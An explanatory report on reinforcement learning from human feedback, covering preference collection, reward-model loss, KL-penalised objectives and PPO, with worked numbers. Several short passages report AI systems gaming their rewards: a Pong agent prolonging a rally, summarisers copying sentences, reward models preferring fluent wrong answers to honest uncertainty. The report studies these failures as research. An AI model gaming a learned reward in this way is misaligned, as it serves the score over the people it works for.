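# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for large language models: how it scales and how it was reproduced in the open

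## What RLHF is and the terms used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In its best-known use, people compare a language model's answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it for their assistants.

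### From predicting text to answering a request

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust it so that it gives a high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

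Training raises this number for the passages in the data. The result is a base model, which has not been taught to treat a prompt as a request.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the effect with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model also gave the right name, but it continued the text as a web page, as it was trained to do.

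OpenAI researchers based their case for RLHF on the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this difference in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and noted that making a model bigger does not in itself remove it. Training a model to imitate good examples helps, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described problems with this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The imitation objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to give some probability to every example in the data, including poor ones.

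### The three steps

The request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which Ouyang and colleagues made up to resemble what OpenAI's customers were typing, can illustrate the three steps of RLHF. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good list, and the developers train the base model to imitate it along with thousands of other example answers. Second, the model writes several lists, people rank them, and the developers train a reward model to predict which list people will prefer. Third, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes new lists, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

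The second step exists because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Many people who could not write an ideal list of career advice can tell which of two lists is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), notes that qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to define with a single correct answer. Comparisons also provide information that examples lack. SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one given text, whereas RLHF grades the whole answer and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to do.

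Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. The first step is not strictly necessary. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) replaced the written examples with something closer to a built-in prompt, and considered only feedback collection, the reward model and reinforcement learning essential.

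### The vocabulary

"Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Formally, it is a function from a situation to a probability for each possible action. In RLHF, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the policy is the language model being trained. An episode usually consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, so in this respect the setting is simpler than a video game.

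Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt someone judged better. It matters who does the judging. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values in general. The model trained on preference data is called the reward model, or the preference model in Anthropic's papers.

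From here on, a model's "size" means its parameter count, the number of adjustable numbers in it. A 7B model has seven billion. The policy and the reward model can differ in size. OpenAI's largest policy in 2022 had 175B parameters, while none of its reward models exceeded 6B. Counts from different papers are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's early papers leave out the parameters that turn tokens into numerical form, and some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, has 106B parameters in total, with 12B active for any one token.

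In this literature, alignment means getting a model to behave as people want it to. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, summarized it as "helpful, honest, and harmless". An alignment tax is the ability a model loses on ordinary tests because of alignment training, and an alignment bonus is the ability it gains. Ouyang and colleagues found a tax when RLHF lowered their models' scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and they reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. The same treatment can produce both effects. When Askell and colleagues gave their models a long prompt of polite, helpful conversations, the small models got worse at writing Python and the 13B and 52B models got better. Because the effect depends on the test and the model's size, a claim that alignment reduces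 capability means little without specifying both.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can inspect what went into it and try to repeat the training. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain that although many teams can now start from a public base model, developers still report little about the later training and leave out the details another team would need most.

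### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had experimented with training on human ratings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work at the scale of modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on tasks like scrambling an egg, which nobody knows how to score with a formula. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip looked better. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it in place of human ratings, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

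With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. With 900, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Atari games were harder, and in one the system never got past the first level using human feedback. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Training had pursued only the part of the goal that the reward model captured. Researchers now call this over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

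Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a 774M-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After training on 5,000 comparisons to continue stories in a given style, the model produced text that people chose over the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The hired labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the model had learned this shortcut along with the preference.

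Stiennon and colleagues responded with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers, and their results made the method well known. People preferred summaries of Reddit posts from their 1.3B model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five percentage points.

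Until then, each model had been trained for one narrow task. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the range of tasks customers gave it, from brainstorming to rewriting, and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3B-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175B GPT-3. In the same year Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants of up to 52B parameters, collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and updating the models about once a week. That November OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, trained with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from small differences in data collection.

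### Human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it admitted that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. One reason OpenAI gave was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to draw on. This is a limit of the method itself, because a reward model trained on preferences scores answers by how much people like them, and people can like an answer that is confident but wrong.

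For some tasks, a program can check the answer against a source of truth. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and assign the reward without a judge. Lambert's group named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model soon after. The method is cheap and its rewards are hard to dispute, but it doesn't work for a request such as five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, because no program can check the answer.

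AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic still used human comparisons to make its models helpful, but had a model judge which answers were harmful, based on written principles. Developers can train a reward model on these judgements, just as they would on human ones. In a more direct variant, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists separately, the AI judge scores each answer during reinforcement learning, so no reward model is needed. More recently, developers have given the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), rubrics make most sense where a task calls for partial credit or depends on something like safety or the quality of an explanation, and much less where an automatic check is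 available. An AI judge costs far less than a human one, but the policy will still learn to produce whatever the judge mistakenly scores too highly.

### Where RLHF stands in 2026

RLHF is now one stage among several in post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It often comes late. The recipe in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) has three rounds of reinforcement learning, almost entirely on checkable tasks, followed by a short RLHF round for chat. Chang and colleagues also put RLHF at the end, arguing that a learned reward is the easiest kind to game and that the model should spend as little time as possible training on it. Some developers leave RLHF out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiable rewards alone, because every training prompt had an automatic check and a reward model would only have added noise.

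How much this reduces RLHF's importance depends on what the model is for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that preference training shapes "taste well and correctness poorly" and that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it. Lambert, writing about general assistants, holds that RLHF and its relatives are core stages that developers cannot easily do without, since tone and format determine much of an answer's usefulness to the reader. These positions are compatible because a coding model can be trained on whether its code passes tests, while a chat assistant mostly gets questions that have no answer key.

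The term "RLHF" is also used for work that collects no new human feedback. Chang and colleagues use it to mean training against a learned reward model. They used a model that somebody else had built and released, and collected no new human judgements themselves. Anyone reading a 2026 paper therefore has to check who made the judgements and when.

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style to answer in. Lambert thinks this understates what post-training does, since reinforcement learning can teach base models to reason at length and score higher across a range of tests. But he agrees that the base model sets most of the potential, and that lighter recipes mainly draw out what is already there. If so, the same feedback should affect small and large models differently. The founding results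 also came from a few companies with private models and paid labellers, so it is unclear how far they depended on those resources. The two questions for this report are what improves and what gets worse as the policy and the reward model grow, and how rebuilding the method in the open, outside the large laboratories, affects the quality of the assistants, who can use them and how safe they are.

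## How human comparisons become a reward model

Developers shape a reward model before they train it, when they pick the prompts, hire the judges and tell them what to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic described their different approaches to this work in detail in 2022.

### Rankings at OpenAI

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also graded replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Because they could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

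Customers of the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on these prompts and let customers try it on a test page called the Playground. The requests typed there supplied most of the later data. The researchers removed personal details and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. About 96% of the data was in English.

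| Use | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

For the ranking prompts, a contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7, noted faults such as invented facts, and then ranked the answers. A ranking compares every pair of answers, so $K$ answers give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI had roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts, even after dropping ties.

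These pairs overlap, so each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass through the data, memorizing the examples and getting worse at predicting new ones. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, since the model had to process each answer only once.

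While the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the finished assistant.

### Conversations at Anthropic

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with the model instead of ranking answers to stored prompts. At each turn they saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

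Bai and colleagues ran two versions of this task. In one, workers asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply counted as the better one in training. Choosing the more harmful reply let workers draw out the worst behaviour they could, but it produced few examples of handling a harmful request well, which increased the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

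Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Staff selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring how often they agreed with anyone else. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges.

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three batches. The first, from a model without any RLHF, held 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. For the second, Anthropic used best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers (usually 16 here) and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. That added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, came from about five weeks of what Anthropic called online training. Roughly once a week, the team trained a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, then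 had the workers compare the new policy's answers.

Anthropic ran the weekly rounds because a reward model trained on mediocre answers has little basis for choosing between two good ones, and an improving policy produces good ones. The final reward model matched the workers' choice 74% of the time in the first batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. To separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, the team trained two policies on data sets of equal size, one drawn entirely from the first batch and the other drawn evenly from all three. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

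Both companies paid their judges, whereas some later open projects relied on volunteers. Another source is the users of a released assistant, who react to its answers without being asked. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions from a public collection of chats. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Some reactions are also misleading, because users complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 such complaints in a data set of 186,000. Without the corrections, their 4B reward model's accuracy at recognizing a justified refusal fell from 90% to 29%, so a few hundred wrong labels can evidently do a lot of damage if they all err in the same direction.

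### From choices to a loss

A comparison records which answer won, but it gives neither answer a score. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p>0$, and that the chance of a judge preferring item $i$ to item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

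An answer of strength 3 should therefore beat an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so Lambert writes each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training reduces, is

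$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives one list of career advice a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a contractor will prefer the first list with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$. If the contractor does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73=0.31$, using natural logarithms. If the contractor prefers the second list, which the model predicted with probability 0.27, the loss is $-\log 0.27=1.31$.

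| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Strength of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted chance. It sets how hard training pushes the two scores apart. The push is strong for a pair in the wrong order and almost zero for a pair that the model already separates by three points.

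Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result as 1.2 and 0.2, so a single score means nothing until someone sets a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Each comparison is also between answers to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't ensure that a score of 1.2 means the same thing on different prompts.

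The predicted percentages are fairly accurate, at least on comparisons like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues grouped comparisons by the gap in score and counted how often the higher-scoring answer had won. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the win rates matched the predictions very closely. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the higher-scoring answer won slightly more often than predicted.

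The basic loss does not depend on how strongly the judge preferred one response over the other. Meta's Llama 2 recipe, as Lambert describes it, subtracts a margin from the score difference, and the margin is larger when the preference is stronger. With a margin of 1, the loss for scores of 1.2 and 0.2 rises from 0.31 to 0.69, so training widens the gap further. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

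The formula also makes assumptions about people that don't always hold, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. The formula doesn't allow for ties. It assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. It also reduces accuracy, safety, tone and everything else to one number, so a safe but useless answer can get the same score as a useful but risky one.

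### Giving a language model a single output

A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach one with a single output:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h_{\text{last}}+b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $h_{\text{last}}$ is the internal state at the final token, when the model has processed both in full. Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and also adjusts the rest of the network. Everything below the new layer comes from a pretrained model, so the reward model starts with what that model learned about language and facts.

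During training, the network scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the two scores are combined only in the loss. The trained model, called a scalar reward model, can therefore score a single answer, which is what reinforcement learning needs. OpenAI trained its 6B version for one pass over the comparisons because it quickly overfit with more passes. Larger reward models tend to predict preferences better, but OpenAI's 175B ones trained less stably and would have needed far more compute to use.

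The same architecture can learn from answers marked right or wrong. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one model on both comparisons and correctness labels, using the pairwise loss for chat and ordinary classification for mathematics and code. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be correct, while a process reward model grades each step of the reasoning.

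### Reward models that write a verdict

A generative reward model can still generate text, so it writes out its judgement. The developer gives it instructions, the user's request and two answers, and it produces a critique followed by a choice. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Its instructions are to compare the answers briefly on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, then give a final letter: A, B, or C for a tie. The model must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

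Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, even when the judge model gives its verdict as a letter. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one way to get this number, which is to use the log-probability that the model assigns to that letter. If the verdict is "A" and the model assigns it a probability of 73%, the reward is −0.31.

The written critique lets the judge reason before it decides and lets developers read its reasons. But those reasons may be bad even when the verdict is right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge can easily be right by luck when there are only two possible verdicts. Training that rewards only a correct verdict will then reinforce whatever critique came before it. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

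Their remedy starts from human-written critiques, which they had for 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons. A second model learns from these to list the points a sound critique should cover, and checks whether the judge got each point right, missed it or misstated it. The judge earns extra reward for covering the points only when its verdict is correct. Judges trained this way did better on seven benchmarks than judges trained on verdicts alone.

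Scalar reward models still have advantages over generative ones. Lambert notes that generative models have tended to score lower on tests of reward models. They also have to write a passage of text, whereas a scalar model produces one number.

### How often people agree

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on its earlier summarization project did so 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, found nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the teams, but in each case another judge would have labeled a good share of the pairs differently.

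Some comparisons would have come out differently if the same person had judged them on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same side only 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the result supports Anthropic's decision to discard comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

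Removing a few careless annotators would not solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently each annotator judged similar cases in a data set about harmful content. Most did better than chance, and inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be. OpenAI's models predicted the choices of the contractors who trained them 72.4% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another (72.6%). That could be close to the maximum. If people split evenly on some pairs and all agree on the rest, even a perfect model would match a given contractor only about 73% of the time. If every pair instead has an equally clear favourite, a perfect model could reach about 84%. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by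 only one contractor each, so we can't tell from the data which case is closer to the truth.

Agreement scores are an imperfect measure of a worker's judgement. At Anthropic, workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower scores because the choices were harder. Workers also often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. Similarly, in one test about American presidential elections, the reward models strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle errors to an honest "I don't know".

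Language models agree with each other more often than people do. In *TaP*, they agreed over 90% of the time, and their judgements were close to human ones. This makes them consistent labellers, but they aren't necessarily right where people disagree, because models may share the same tendencies.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The researchers' own preferences influenced the labels through the instructions they wrote and the doubtful cases they settled in a shared chat room. The customers whose prompts they used were admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

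To test whether the model had learned only its own labellers' tastes, the researchers hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, down from 72.4% on the groups used for training. What the models learned therefore carried over to new people, but those people were much like the training labellers. The held-out labellers came from the same two suppliers and, although they had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group did.

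Later tests on a wider range of opinions are less reassuring. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models' scores on controversial topics with the views of different demographic groups, and found that the models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates one such bias by changing only the demographic detail in a prompt and keeping the answer identical. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a current open reward model, systematically scored the answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced this family of models, had already questioned whether a single reward model can capture the full range of human preferences.

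Suppose seven of ten people prefer the first of two answers. The reward model's total loss over their ten votes is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.7, which means a gap of about 0.85. The same gap could come from ten people who all lean slightly towards the first answer or from seven firm supporters and three firm opponents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes such training as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining people's interests that nobody chose openly. Pooling more judges does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the result still depends on whom the developers sampled and how the loss weighs them.

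Taking a majority vote before training would hide the three dissenters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses data sets with several votes on each pair, so that a reward model can train on the proportion of votes for each answer. It also examines models that output a spread as well as a score. A wide spread could mark the answers on which people divide. Drawing on more people may help too. When Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, the ones with ten times as many users produced reward models that were more accurate on a benchmark, but that accuracy does not show whether the models treat minorities more fairly.

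Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that could be conditioned on a particular group's preferences, or that the group could easily adapt. Yang tried the simplest version of this, using prompts to steer reward models towards a target group's views, and found that prompting was not enough to overcome the models' biases.

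## How the language model is trained against the reward

A trained reward model can score any number of new answers without further human judgements, and developers use these scores to train the policy.

### The objective

For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

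The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

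If the policy gives an answer four times the probability that the reference model does, the KL term for that answer is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Training multiplies this term by $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so 50 units of KL divergence reduce the reward by one point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from those answers risks over-optimization. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer. When OpenAI varied $\beta$, people rated the answers highest at about 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

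### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for every answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With the formula for $\pi^*$ substituted in, the objective for one prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

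Suppose the reference model can give only two lists of career advice. It gives a dull list with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the dull list keeps its weight of 0.9, while the good one gets $0.1\times e^{2}=0.74$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the dull list a probability of 0.55 and the good one 0.45.

| $\beta$ | Factor for one point of reward | Probability of the good list | KL divergence |
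|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

A policy that always gave the good list would receive the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3. At $\beta=0.5$, the penalty would be 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The untrained reference model scores 0.1, and the best mixture scores 0.25.

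Adding the same amount to both rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, so it does not matter that a reward model's scores have no natural zero. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, so the ideal policy only reweights answers that the reference model could already have given.

Developers can't apply the formula directly to a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Instead, they train the model to approximate the solution.

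### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches it in many small steps. OpenAI's runs show what happens in each.

First, the policy writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. Suppose it gives one list of career advice a score of 1.2.

The program then subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. For each token, the penalty is $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's. If the differences add up to 15 over the whole list, the penalty is $0.02\times15=0.3$ and the total reward is 0.9. The program applies the penalty at every token but adds the score of 1.2 only at the last one.

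The third stage estimates the advantage, or how much better the answer turned out than expected. A value model (also called a critic) predicts the reward still to come at each token. If it predicted 0.5 at the start of the list, the advantage there is about $0.9-0.5=0.4$. Without this baseline, an ordinary answer to an easy prompt would get more credit than an excellent answer to a hard one. PPO normally blends the actual outcome with the value model's later predictions to make the estimate less noisy.

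Finally, the policy is updated to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. The clip function holds the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it and has a positive advantage. Once its probability reaches 0.36, raising it further adds nothing to the objective, so this token stops pushing. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.24. If an update moves the token the wrong way, the minimum in the formula leaves the correcting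 push in place.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of answers, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from the reference model over the whole of training. OpenAI split each batch into eight parts, updated the policy once on each, then discarded the answers and sampled new ones. A full run used 500 batches, or 256,000 answers.

PPO needs four models in memory, and trains two of them:

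| Model | What it does | Trained during PPO? | Size in OpenAI's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | 175B |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 175B |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No | 6B |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes | 6B |

OpenAI started the value model as a copy of the reward model. It kept both at 6 billion parameters for every policy size, which made policies of different sizes easier to compare.

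### PPO-ptx: mixing pretraining back in

To reduce the alignment tax that plain PPO imposed on OpenAI's models, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

They called this version PPO-ptx and named the resulting models InstructGPT. They mixed in eight pretraining examples for each answer in the reinforcement learning run and set $\gamma$ to 27.8. The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few worked examples of the task.

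| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mixture fully restored three of the five scores and recovered most of the loss in the other two. It worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. A model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the loss.

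Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead. On the 1.3B model, they raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times the usual value, but the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty measures the difference between the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that are rarely needed for those prompts.

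Mixing pretraining text into PPO doubled the training time but had little effect on how often labellers preferred the answers. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model still took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that Anthropic's 13B and 52B models improved on nearly all ordinary tests after RLHF without any pretraining text mixed in, so not every model needs it.

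### DPO: training on the pairs directly

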